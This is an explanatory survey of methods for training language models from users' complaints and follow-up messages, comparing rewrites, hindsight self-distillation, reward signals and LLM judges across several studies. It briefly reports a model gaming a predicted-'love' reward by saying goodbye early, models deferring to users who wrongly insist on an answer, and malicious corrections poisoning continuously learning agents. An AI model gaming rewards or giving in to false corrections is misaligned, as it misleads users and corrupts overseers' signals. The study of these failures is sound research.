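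The players were paid workers, but nobody asked them for feedback. After each round of games, the unmodified version of the same model, IDEFICS2-8B, labeled each of the players' reactions. It counted words like "good", or moving on to the next shape, as positive, and corrections such as "undo" as negative. It didn't need to be good at the game to do this, because people express approval and frustration in much the same way whatever the task. When the workers later judged a sample of the same messages, they rated over 90% of those the model had labeled positive as either positive or neutral.

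Chen and colleagues compared three ways to use the labels: imitating only the actions that got positive reactions, learning from both positive and negative reactions with KTO, and learning from both with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a positive reaction earned a reward of 1, a neutral one 0 and a negative one −0.1. They also reduced the penalty for an action as the model became less likely to choose it. If the model had chosen a shape with 40% probability and would now choose it with only 10% probability, the penalty shrank to a quarter. Without this correction, training could keep penalizing choices that the model had almost stopped making.

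Imitating only the positive cases worked best. Over six rounds of training, the share of successful games rose from 31% to 82%, and the average game shortened from 8.9 turns to 6.7. To check whether the players had improved instead of the model, Chen and colleagues brought back the original model for the last round. It succeeded in 33% of its games, so player improvement doesn't explain the gain. Pairs of people succeeded in every game. The experiment took 7,230 games and cost $11,180.

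Chen and colleagues suggest that the complaints helped little because they ruled out one selection without showing which of the many others was right. KTO even led the model to produce invalid commands after several rounds.

The game suits this method unusually well. The player knows the right answer and sees at once which shapes the model has selected, so the player is unlikely to approve a wrong selection. Moving on to the next shape is also usually a sign that the last one was right, though moving on is a much weaker sign in open conversation. Chen and colleagues expect that training on the game weakened the model's other abilities.

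The method for turning a user's reaction into a reward can be much simpler than a language model. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) computes a reward between −1 and 1 by looking for keywords in the user's next message. The reward is lower if the user complains or has to repeat a preference, and higher if the user carries on without doing either. If the next message is not very similar to what came before, the reward shrinks toward zero, because the message may not be a reaction.

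### Predicting the reaction

A developer can also score an answer before anyone reacts to it, by estimating how likely a satisfied reaction is. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (2020) used an early chat model to measure how probable user remarks like "Wow!" or "That's not very interesting" were after a given reply. *Open-Domain Dialog Evaluation using Follow-Ups Likelihood* (2022) simplified this by adding up the log-likelihoods of a fixed set of follow-ups. Both papers used the method to evaluate conversations.

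*Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) turned it into a training signal. The researchers wrote ten positive and ten negative follow-ups for each of three qualities: whether the answer showed understanding, whether it was engaging and whether it followed instructions. For each quality, the score of an answer is

$$s = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{f \in F^{+}} \log P(f \mid \text{request, answer}) - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{f \in F^{-}} \log P(f \mid \text{request, answer})$$

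where $F^{+}$ and $F^{-}$ are the positive and negative follow-ups. The reward is the average over the three qualities.

In an invented example with one positive and one negative follow-up, the language model might give "You did a fantastic job following my instructions" a probability of 1 in 1,000 after the one-paragraph summary, and "You didn't adhere to my instructions" 1 in 20,000. The positive follow-up is 20 times as likely, so the score is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3.0. After the bulleted list, the probabilities might be 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 4,000, for a score of about 0.7, so the one-paragraph summary scores higher.

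The score is much more accurate when it subtracts the negative part from the positive part than when it uses either part alone. With Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) simulating the user, the full score picked the better of two answers 66.4% of the time, averaged over eight benchmarks. Using only the positive or only the negative follow-ups lowered this to between 54% and 58%. One likely reason is that some conversations make any short comment more probable, whether kind or unkind, and the subtraction cancels this out.

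ArmoRM was more accurate than the follow-up score, at 76.3%. The gap narrowed when the researchers first trained the language model on 100,000 written critiques that GPT-3.5 had rephrased as if a user were speaking. This raised the follow-up score's accuracy to 71.0%.

The researchers also used the scores to choose pairs for DPO. This raised Llama 3's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 28.7 to 33.2 without any outside labels. The same method lowered Qwen2's score from 29.7 to 28.8, but the version trained on critiques raised it to 34.3. Under the same conditions, using ArmoRM's scores raised Llama 3 to 41.4.

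The score reflects a language model's prediction of what a user would write. No real user is involved, so the score is closer to an LLM judge's rating than to a record of anyone's reaction. It could be useful for a company with no users yet, but it can't reveal complaints that the model wouldn't predict.

A model can also learn to raise its score without giving better answers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) scores answers by the predicted chance that a user will react with "love". The paper's examples include high-scoring replies that end the conversation early by saying goodbye.

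### What a score leaves out

Converting a complaint into a score discards the information about what went wrong. WildReward's instructions give a 2 out of 4 to both "I said one paragraph" and "You calculated the last step wrong", and a 1 to the bare complaint "This is wrong". The score therefore depends more on how users object than on how much harm the mistake could do. A curt objection from the tenant to a list of bullets would score lower than a polite explanation that the chatbot had misread the notice period.

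A score also applies to the whole answer. In the YES-or-NO example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, the chatbot wrote "YES, water is wet", and the complaint is about everything except the first word, but a low score counts against that word too. Similarly, a low score for the bulleted list would count against its facts, even if the tenant was happy with all of them.

Training can recover some of this information. WildReward's input includes the request as well as the answer, so after enough similar cases it could learn to score bulleted lists low when users ask for one paragraph. This doesn't work if the complaint contains information that wasn't in the request. If the tenant had written "I need this in German" but had not mentioned German in the original request, the 2 would count against a good English summary, and nothing in the reward model's input would explain the low score.

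The number also doesn't indicate what the chatbot should have written instead. Chen and colleagues list the use of a single number as a limitation of their method and suggest that the model could extract an explanation in words from the user's reaction.

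## How can a model learn from the words of a complaint?

In the lease example, the tenant's "I said one paragraph" shows both that the answer failed and how to fix it, but a score records only the failure. Some methods use the fix by having a language model rewrite the failed answer to suit the complaint, then pairing the two versions as a preference pair. Others leave the answer unchanged and work out which of its words the model would have avoided if it had seen the complaint first. JUICER rewrote bad replies in 2022, but it needed a model trained specially to write corrections. Newer methods rely on the fact that current language models can usually revise an answer when a user complains.

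### Turning a complaint into a better answer

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, built 20,281 preference pairs from WildChat conversations. They are a different team from the one behind JUICER. Their method has three steps, and GPT-4o does most of the work:

1. **Finding the feedback.** GPT-4o labels each user message with signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, nine of each, adapted from SPUR's rubrics. "I said one paragraph" could count as a request for revision or as a complaint about style, a category whose definition mentions bullet points and paragraphs.
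2. **Building the pair.** GPT-4o summarizes what the user wants, such as "The user wants a single paragraph", and writes a new answer with that summary in its instructions. The new answer becomes the better one, and the answer that drew the complaint becomes the worse one.
3. **Checking against the user's wishes.** An LLM judge compares answers, using the summary of the user's preferences as a checklist.

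In the lease example, the resulting pair marks a paragraph as a better response to the tenant's original request than a bulleted list. This avoids the problem with using the answer that the tenant eventually received, which benefited from a clearer request. But the request in the pair ends before the complaint, so if the tenant asked for a German version only later, nothing in the request would explain why the better response is in German.

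The checklist matters because, with no checklist, GPT-4o often preferred answers written without the user's preferences. Even with it, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on only 57% of comparisons, though two annotators agreed with each other on only 63%. GPT-4o's labels from the first step also matched human labels imperfectly. Agreement (kappa) was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, and the method depends most on messages that express dissatisfaction.

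Shi and colleagues trained three small open models to imitate the better answers, then applied DPO to the pairs. For comparison, they trained the same models on UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset in which GPT-4 picks the better answer without any user's reaction. GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers in both datasets. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted so that longer answers gain no advantage.

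| Model | Before training | After UltraFeedback | After WildFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi 3 | 24.3 | 32.5 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3 | 22.9 | 32.2 | 34.2 |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7 | 40.6 | 39.4 |

Models trained without any complaints showed most of the same improvement, so most of it probably came from learning to write more like GPT-4o. WildFeedback was about two points ahead for two models and one point behind for the third. The datasets also contain different requests, so even the two-point lead may not come from the complaints.

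On WildFeedback's own test set of 540 requests, from users whose conversations were not in the training data, the Llama 3 model trained on WildFeedback beat the one trained on UltraFeedback in 45.5% of comparisons and lost 38.8%. When the comparisons used the users' preferences as a checklist, it won 50.8%. The researchers had chosen test requests whose preferences resembled many others in the data, so the result shows that the model learned common preferences but gives little evidence about unusual ones.

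### Adding what the user usually wants

One tenant's dislike of bullet points shouldn't change the answers that everyone gets. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues found that 36% seemed to prefer concise answers and 50% expansive ones. They therefore train the model on each user's complaints together with a short profile of that user. A language model writes the profile from the user's messages in several conversations, listing up to five points about how they like the assistant to respond. The tenant's profile might include "prefers plain prose to lists".

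In their first method, user-guided rewrites, Llama 3.1 8B revises the failed answer using the follow-up message. Its instructions are to avoid making the answer much longer, ignore unsafe suggestions and not mention the feedback. DPO then trains the same model to prefer the rewrite to the original, with the user's profile in the prompt for both. If the profile includes "prefers plain prose", the model can learn to write a paragraph for users like the tenant and keep its lists for others. This helps with lasting preferences, but a wish that applies only to one request, such as a summary in German, may never appear in the profile.

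The second method, user-based rewards, covers requests that received no feedback. The model writes 64 answers to a request, and an existing reward model scores them using the user's profile. The best and worst answers form a preference pair. A user's past complaints can then affect how the model answers a new question, even if the user never reacts to that answer.

Jin and colleagues compared the two methods with versions that ignored the user. In one version, the model wrote a fresh answer without the complaint or the original answer as input, and DPO trained it to prefer the fresh answer. In the other, the reward model scored answers without the user's profile. They tested the models on the last five conversations of 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 compared each model's answer with ChatGPT's original one, taking the user's profile into account. The table shows the share of these comparisons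 that each model won, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has no user profiles.

| Training | Wins, no profile in prompt | Wins, profile in prompt | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.5% | 31.3% | 20.9% |
| Fresh answers | 46.3% | 47.3% | 34.7% |
| Reward model without profiles | 47.9% | 48.4% | 77.0% |
| User-guided rewrites | 52.0% | 54.9% | 35.2% |
| User-based rewards | 51.3% | 52.5% | 77.9% |

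Using the complaint added 6 to 8 points over fresh answers on the test with real users' requests, but almost nothing on AlpacaEval. The large gains on AlpacaEval came from the reward model, whether or not it was given a profile. The o3 judge also used a profile that a language model had inferred in the same way as the training profiles, so the test partly measures how well a model matches such profiles. In a small check, ten people preferred the model trained on user-guided rewrites to the untrained one 72.6% of the time.

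The rewrites need heavy filtering. Jin and colleagues drop any rewrite that the reward model, given the user's profile, scores below the original. They also drop pairs whose rejected answer is short, because short answers often follow unclear requests, and pairs whose scores are far apart, which they take as a sign that the request was ambiguous. With these filters, user-guided rewrites gained 23.4 points on the test with real users' requests and 17.7 on standard benchmarks, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 without them.

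The reward model can therefore reject a response that a user asked for. If it gave higher scores to neatly formatted lists, it could reject the paragraph that the tenant wanted. The length filter might also drop the tenant's complaint, because a bulleted summary of a lease is fairly short.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether complaints can improve reasoning, simulating the users because they had no suitable logs. They took 10,000 incorrect solutions to math problems from a dataset in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. A simulated user pointed to the first bad step, with a message such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", and Llama revised the solution. Training on the revisions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. Accuracy rose on all four, including two that cover science and general knowledge rather than math.

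Jin and colleagues call this feedback realistic because it contains no corrections, but their simulated user always knows which step went wrong, which most people asking for help with a proof don't. They also didn't train a model on fresh solutions without the complaints, so we can't tell how much of the five-point gain came from pointing out the mistake.

### Scoring the old answer in hindsight

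A rewrite changes the whole answer, so the pair doesn't identify which part was at fault. Kleine Buening and colleagues get a separate signal for each token without writing a new answer. They give the model the same request again with the user's next message added, introduced as "a future user message" that should guide the answer. They then compute how probable each token of the old answer is in this new context, and compare that with its original probability:

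$$A_i = \log \frac{p(y_i \mid \text{request, complaint, earlier tokens})}{p(y_i \mid \text{request, earlier tokens})}$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer the user complained about, and $A_i$ is its advantage, which is negative if the complaint makes the token less likely. Training makes tokens with negative advantages less probable and those with positive advantages more probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

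Suppose the chatbot gave the first bullet mark in the lease summary a probability of 0.6, and the probability falls to 0.06 when the model also sees the complaint "I said one paragraph". The advantage is log(0.06/0.6), or about −2.3, so training makes the model much less likely to start a list after such a request. If the rent amount has a probability of 0.9 in both cases, its advantage is 0 and training doesn't push its probability up or down. A single score for the whole answer can't distinguish the bullet mark from the rent amount in this way.

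This method is called self-distillation. In distillation, one model learns to imitate another, and here the teacher is the same model with the complaint in its prompt. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that following the advantages is, on average, the same as moving the model's predictions toward the teacher's. After training, the complaint no longer has to be in the prompt.

The signal is weaker after the first mistake. Once an answer contains one bullet, even a model given the complaint may assign a high probability to another, so the later bullets could have advantages near zero. Penalizing the first bullet is probably enough in this case. But *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of training scores each token given the ones already written, and doesn't account for how a different choice would have changed the rest of the answer.

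Kleine Buening and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that the method pursues what users want. It assumes that users are more likely to send messages that bring them a higher reward, and that the model updates its answer by Bayes' rule after seeing the message. The log-ratio for a whole answer then equals the user's hidden reward for that answer, minus a normalizing term. They call these assumptions idealized, and the second fits complaints poorly. The tenant is much more likely to write "I said one paragraph" after a list than after a paragraph, so a model that applied Bayes' rule literally would treat the complaint as evidence that the answer was a list and make the list more probable. The method works only if the model takes the complaint as guidance for a better answer, which is how the prompt presents it.

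To test the method, Kleine Buening and colleagues took about 14,000 WildFeedback conversations that contained follow-up messages, with about 50,000 follow-ups in total. They used only the conversations, not the dataset's pairs or labels. They trained four models and tested each one before and after training. The benchmarks included IFEval, which checks whether answers follow instructions, and MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge.

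| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo 3 after supervised fine-tuning, 7 billion | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
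| Olmo 3 after DPO, 7 billion | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Most scores rose, but many gains were under a point. The smaller Qwen3 model had the only clear loss, falling from 9.0 to 7.8 on the hard prompts, which are mostly math and coding. It also gained the most on AlpacaEval.

WildFeedback contains only about 3% of WildChat's conversations, chosen because they contain feedback. When Kleine Buening and colleagues instead trained the larger Qwen3 model on 14,000 random WildChat conversations, its scores still rose on AlpacaEval (to 50.7) and IFEval (to 84.5) but fell on the hard prompts (to 13.4).

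The method can use unfiltered data partly because irrelevant messages have little effect. In one example, the user asks for a friendly email to a teammate and then asks "What is 27*4?" The second question hardly changes the probabilities the model gives to the words in the email, so their advantages are close to zero. When the user instead asks for a more formal version, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" get large negative advantages. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this pattern in 24 chosen conversations, with small positive advantages after some changes of subject. A message can also be relevant without being a complaint. If the tenant likes the summary and then asks for a shorter version to text to a friend, the method would probably penalize the long version.

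The method can also adapt a model to one person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who wanted concise, casual answers for beginners, the smaller Qwen3 model beat its original version in more than 85% of comparisons. When the user switched to the opposite preferences, the model adapted to those too. But this user did nothing except comment on the style of every answer, while most real users rarely comment.

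### Logs written by other models

The answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so a researcher who trains Llama or Qwen on these conversations is using complaints about a different model. Training a model to imitate the answers can make it much worse. When Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3 model on the answers in WildFeedback, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 and its IFEval score from 81.9 to 73.2. Some of the answers came from a model weaker than Qwen3, and users had complained in more than half of the conversations.

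A subtler problem with learning from advantages is that the log contains the answers GPT-4 tended to write, while the method should learn from answers in proportion to how often the model in training would write them. Weighting each token by the ratio of the two models' probabilities could correct for this, much as search researchers weight clicks by the chance that a user saw the result. WildChat doesn't include GPT-4's probabilities, so Kleine Buening and colleagues leave out the correction and accept a biased estimate. They also tried to approximate the missing probabilities by training a model to imitate the logged answers, but this made little difference.

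Jin and colleagues keep only the users' messages and have Llama, the model in training, write new answers to replace ChatGPT's. The users never saw these answers, so a complaint may not apply to them. Suppose ChatGPT answered the tenant's request with a list, and Llama answers it with a paragraph. The next message in the log is still "I said one paragraph", so a rewrite based on it would correct a mistake Llama didn't make. Llama is given the surrounding conversation when it writes the new answers, which may reduce such mismatches, but Jin and colleagues don't report how often they occur.

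Shi and colleagues offer a version of WildFeedback in which the model being trained writes both answers, one with the user's preferences in its instructions and one without. They keep a pair only if the LLM judge finds that the first answer fits the preferences better. On AlpacaEval, Qwen 2 scored higher when trained on its own answers than on GPT-4o's (42.6 against 39.4), but Phi 3 and Llama 3 scored higher with GPT-4o's (34.9 against 29.0, and 34.2 against 30.1). Answers from a stronger model can evidently be more useful for training than answers that suit the learner's own habits.

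### Agents that learn while people use them

An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as reading and writing files. Wang and colleagues trained one such agent, the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw, while simulated users gave it work. After each action, the system extracts up to two signals from what happens next, which may be a reply from the user or the output of a tool.

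The evaluative signal is a score of +1, −1 or 0 from a language model that judges whether the action succeeded. The judge is instructed to count any request for a change as negative. The directive signal is a hint of one to three sentences about what the agent should have done. The judge writes one only if the user's reply contains a useful correction. For example, "I said one paragraph" would get −1 and a hint such as "Write the summary as one paragraph without bullets." "Thanks, that's what I needed" would get +1 and no hint.

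The agent learns from the hint by self-distillation, as in Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, but the prompt contains the hint instead of the user's raw message. To keep training stable, Wang and colleagues have the judge write three hints and pick the one under which the model's most likely next tokens overlap most with those it would choose without a hint. They also cap each token's change in log-probability, in these experiments at 1 in either direction, so the bullet mark's −2.3 would count as −1. Without a cap, a few extreme values can dominate the training.

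Wang and colleagues tested this with three simulated users. A student wanted homework answers without bold text or numbered lists, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. None of them mentioned their preferences at the start of a session. The table shows how many sessions the agent needed, on average, before its first answer satisfied the user in three sessions in a row. Mem0 and Cognee store notes about the user for the agent to read, without changing the model itself.

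| Method | Three users share one model | One model per user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both signals | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Evaluative signal only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Directive signal only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Learning from hints alone was slowest, even though each hint contains more information than a score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the score being available after almost every action, while many replies contain no correction to turn into a hint. Combining hints and scores worked best, but when each user had their own model, the combination was no better than storing notes, which needs no training. Notes take up space in every prompt, but a user can read and delete them, whereas a preference stored in a model's weights is hard to find or remove.

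The test was easy in some respects. A simple check of length, formatting or stock phrases could show whether an answer met these users' preferences, and the users kept asking for changes until they were satisfied, whereas real users might give up after the second bad answer. Wang and colleagues also warn that malicious corrections could corrupt a model that learns continuously, and that a model trained on one person's messages may contain private information.

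### When the model misreads the complaint

All of these methods assume that a language model can work out what a complaint asks for. A short complaint means little without the conversation before it. In WildChat, a user asked for a 2,000-word essay and then objected, "i said 2000 + word". To understand this, a model needs to see both the request and the essay, which was too short.

Smaller models are worse at acting on such messages. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4o's new answers matched the user's preferences more than 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for the smaller models. Kleine Buening and colleagues suspect that models with fewer parameters or less instruction training get a weaker or less stable signal from follow-up messages. Their results only partly support this, since the smallest model had both the biggest gain and the clearest loss. In Wang and colleagues' test, a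 larger model did not learn faster. A Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters needed 12.5 sessions, compared with 10.3 for the one with 4 billion.

It can help to have a model interpret the feedback before training on it. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) tested this with feedback from an agent's environment. When the teacher saw only what happened after each action, the trained agent scored 4.5 points lower than when the teacher also had a written diagnosis and the final outcome. Most of the difference came from the diagnosis, since removing the other two pieces of information lowered the score by only one point. The quality of the interpretation matters too. In Wang and colleagues' test with the larger model, picking one of the three hints at random raised the number of sessions from 12.5 to 16.1, about the same as using no hints. *Environmental Feedback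 Modeling Matters* (2026) keeps the original instructions in the teacher's prompt so that the teacher can judge the result against what the agent was supposed to do.

A model can also understand a complaint correctly and still learn the wrong lesson, because the user may be mistaken. If the tenant answers the correct "Three months" with "That's wrong, it's always one month", the model might defer to the tenant. A rewrite would then say one month, and DPO would train the model to prefer it to the correct answer. In self-distillation, the word "three" would get a negative advantage. With the lease in the prompt, a capable model can check the claim and keep its answer, but the prompt often has nothing to check it against. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself tell a benign signal from an adversarial one. They suggest adding principles to the hindsight prompt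 on how to interpret feedback, but they haven't tested this.

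## Is the feedback too noisy to improve a model?

The methods in the last section assume that a model writes a better answer when given the user's complaint. Liu and colleagues tested this on real chat logs in 2025, got mixed results and called user feedback a noisy learning signal. Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in 2026 that the feedback is useful and that automatic graders fail to detect the improvement.

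### Answering again, with and without the complaint

Liu and colleagues collected 2,000 exchanges in which a detector had found a complaint, 1,000 each from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. GPT-4o-mini, which they treat as stronger than the chatbots in the logs, then answered each request twice. It wrote one answer after seeing only the request. For the other, it also saw the original answer and the complaint, and revised that answer to address the complaint.

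Given only the request as context, a reward model built on Llama 3 scored the complaint-based answer above the other answer in 19% of pairs from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 9% from WildChat. When the context also included the complaint, it did so in 48% and 44% of pairs, respectively.

The low figures are easy to explain. If the tenant asks for a summary of the lease and then says it should have been in German, a grader that sees only the request will reasonably prefer an English summary. The higher figures are more damaging, because the grader had been told what the user wanted and still didn't favor the answer written to provide it.

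But the complaint-based answer also started from a draft by a weaker chatbot, which was Vicuna-13B for most of the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations. GPT-4o-mini may have kept some of the draft's structure and mistakes, which it couldn't do when it answered from scratch. The 48% therefore reflects any benefit from the complaint combined with any harm from the draft, and the experiment can't separate the two.

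The same reward model also scored the answers that users received before and after a complaint, to test the assumption that the later one is better. Even with the complaint as input, it scored the later answer higher only 58% of the time on LMSYS-Chat-1M and 74% on WildChat. By this measure, about four in ten preference pairs built from consecutive answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M would have the worse answer labelled as the better one.

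### Training on the new answers

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate GPT-4o-mini's answers. Each training set came from 20,000 conversations, and they repeated each run five times. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which come from real users and are about five times as long. GPT-4 graded the answers. In the table, higher scores are better, and WildBench scores can be negative.

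| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M: random requests, from scratch | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M: requests that drew complaints, from scratch | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M: the same requests, complaint-based | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
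| WildChat: random requests, from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| WildChat: requests that drew complaints, from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat: the same requests, complaint-based | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on complaint-based answers gave a higher MT-Bench score than training on answers written from scratch in three of four comparisons, and the same score in the fourth. It gave a lower WildBench score in all four. The biggest drop was for Mistral trained on WildChat, which scored 31.8 instead of 51.7. Vicuna scored lower on WildBench after training on complaint-based answers than before any training.

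Liu and colleagues offer two possible explanations but test neither. Training aimed at a model's failures may help on easy tasks but not on much harder ones. Alternatively, WildBench requests state clearly what the user wants, and a model that has learned to infer unspoken wishes may follow such instructions less closely. The second explanation fits their training data, which leave out the complaint and so teach the model to satisfy wishes that the request never mentions. Guessing might help with a short, vague question but do harm when the user has given detailed requirements.

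The results also cast doubt on simply using complaints to find requests that a model handles badly, then training on good answers to them. With answers written from scratch, training on requests that had drawn complaints worked better than training on random ones for Vicuna on MT-Bench, but worse for Mistral. On WildBench it worked no better in any of the four cases. Vague requests might explain this on LMSYS-Chat-1M, where the requests that drew complaints were less specific than average. They don't explain it on WildChat, where the two sets of requests were about equally good and Mistral still lost more than four points on WildBench.

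KTO training uses only whether each reaction was good or bad. Training Vicuna this way on reactions from LMSYS-Chat-1M left its MT-Bench score at 6.09 and lowered its WildBench score to 21.3. Mistral's MT-Bench score rose with KTO, but by less than when it was trained to imitate GPT-4o-mini.

### Planted errors and real complaints

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether complaints help a model fix a known mistake. They took 500 difficult requests about programming, math and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model, and had Gemini 3 Flash make four flawed versions of each answer by swapping a cause with its effect, deleting an essential detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a logical condition. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive accounts loses its condition and would delete every account. Gemini also wrote a short complaint of the kind a user might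 send.

Two models, the large Gemini 3 Flash and the small Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, then revised the faulty answers, once with the complaint and once without it. Both revisions started from the same faulty answer, so this comparison avoids the problem of the weak draft in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

The second test used 1,000 real complaints from the ShareLM collection. Gemini 3 Flash first removed complaints that reflected one person's taste or circumstances, keeping the 47.9% that it classified as likely to improve the answer for anyone asking the same question. An annotator checked a sample of these decisions and agreed with 86.1% of them.

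Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the revisions in two ways. First, it read the complaint and judged whether each revision had dealt with it. In a separate test, it saw both revisions and the conversation up to the original request, but not the complaint, and picked the better revision or declared a tie. The last column of the table covers only the cases where the complaint-based revision fixed the problem and the other one didn't.

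| Test | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with it | Judge chose the complaint-based revision, all cases | Judge chose it when only it fixed the problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 27.2% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% | 51.2% | 80.8% |
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% | 32.5% | 34.0% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% | 35.0% | 54.0% |

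(For the small model on planted errors, the paper also gives 49.2% and 80.8% as the shares fixed.)

In every test, complaints increased the share of problems the models fixed. With planted errors, even a complaint that only said the answer was wrong raised the large model's fix rate from 86.3% to 89.7% and the small model's from 49.2% to 59.5%. But when the planted error was a reversed cause and effect, this kind of complaint lowered the large model's fix rate from 84.8% to 79.6%.

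The judge often failed to choose the revision that fixed the error. With planted errors and the large model, it chose the only correct revision in 54.6% of 205 cases. It could recognize the errors, since it picked the original over the damaged version at least 96.6% of the time when nothing else had changed. But the two revisions differed in many ways, and those written without a complaint made more changes to style. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the judge rewards this stylistic polish.

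They also found that models are worse at judging errors they can't fix on their own. Gemini 3 Flash compared the small model's revisions, one of which had fixed the error. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix without help, and 72.2% for errors it had fixed only with the complaint. If this holds generally, LLM judges are least reliable on the errors where users' feedback helps most.

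### How far the reply reaches

The planted-error result is solid, since annotators who checked a sample of the judgments about whether an error was fixed agreed closely with the judge (kappa 0.81). But the simulated user was always right and, in the main test, also gave the correction. Under those conditions, the large model gained only nine points, because it found most errors without being told about them.

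The real complaints are weaker evidence, because nobody knows what the right answer was. "Fixed" here means that the revision did what the complaint asked. Each model wrote one of its two revisions with the complaint in its prompt, so that revision was almost certain to score higher. If the tenant wrongly insists that the notice period is one month, a revision that gives in would count as fixed, unless the filter had already removed the complaint. Human annotators also agreed only weakly with the judge about which real complaints were resolved (kappa 0.24). The rise from 70% to 89% shows that models can follow complaints, but it is little evidence that the answers became more correct.

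The 34% figure has the same problem, since the same unreliable label determined which cases counted as fixed only by the complaint-based revision. With the large model, the judge chose that revision in 34.0% of those cases, barely more than the 32.5% across all real cases. With planted errors, where the label is reliable, the corresponding rates were 54.6% and 27.2%. The experiment can't show whether the judge fails to recognize real fixes or many of the supposed fixes weren't improvements.

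Withholding the complaint from the judge may also hide the one fact that separates the two answers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found in a similar case that what a judge sees can matter more than which judge it is. They asked three judges, whose prices differed at least tenfold, to check claims with and without the source text. With the source, the judges' balanced accuracy rose from between 0.57 and 0.59 to between 0.78 and 0.80, where 0.5 is chance.

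Showing the judge the complaint creates the opposite bias, because the judge may then reward answers that obey a mistaken user. In one condition, the reward model that Liu and colleagues used was given the complaint, and even then it scored the complaint-based answer higher only about half the time. The reply doesn't explain that result, though the weak drafts might.

The reply also applies better to Liu and colleagues' reward-model comparison than to their training experiment. If judges miss errors that they couldn't fix themselves, the problem should be worst when the judge is no stronger than the model it grades. That may well have been the case when a Llama 3 reward model compared two answers by GPT-4o-mini. In the training experiment, GPT-4 graded models with 7 billion parameters, which is more like the small-model test, where the judge was right 80.8% of the time. GPT-4 also used the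 same grading instructions on both benchmarks, yet complaint-based training raised scores on MT-Bench and lowered them on WildBench. For the reply to explain this, the judge's bias would have to appear only on WildBench. This is possible, since the questions differ, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues have no evidence for it because they trained no models. They say only that they expect their findings to hold in training.

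### Other training results

Jin and colleagues' user-guided rewrites provide a third comparison between complaint-based answers and fresh ones. The rewrites won 38.5% of AlpacaEval comparisons and the fresh answers 31.0%, but the two did about the same once the scores were adjusted for length, so much of the rewrites' apparent lead came from longer answers. The two methods were also close on Arena-Hard (51.2 and 50.0). As the last section described, the rewrites' advantage was clearest when the judge had a profile of the user.

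Jin and colleagues also found that imitating the better answers worked less well than training on pairs with DPO, which also teaches the model what to avoid. Liu and colleagues only imitated the complaint-based answers, so the training method may explain some of their losses. Unlike Liu and colleagues, Jin and colleagues discarded many rewrites that a reward model scored poorly, and they gained little without this filter. Their result supports using complaints after heavy filtering, but the raw feedback may still be noisy.

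The self-distillation method of Kleine Buening and colleagues improved scores on IFEval, whose instructions a program can check, and MMLU-Pro, which has known answers. Biased LLM judges can't explain these gains, but the gains are small. They are also measured against the same model before training, so they don't show how much the complaints contributed beyond the extra training itself.

### What a decisive test needs

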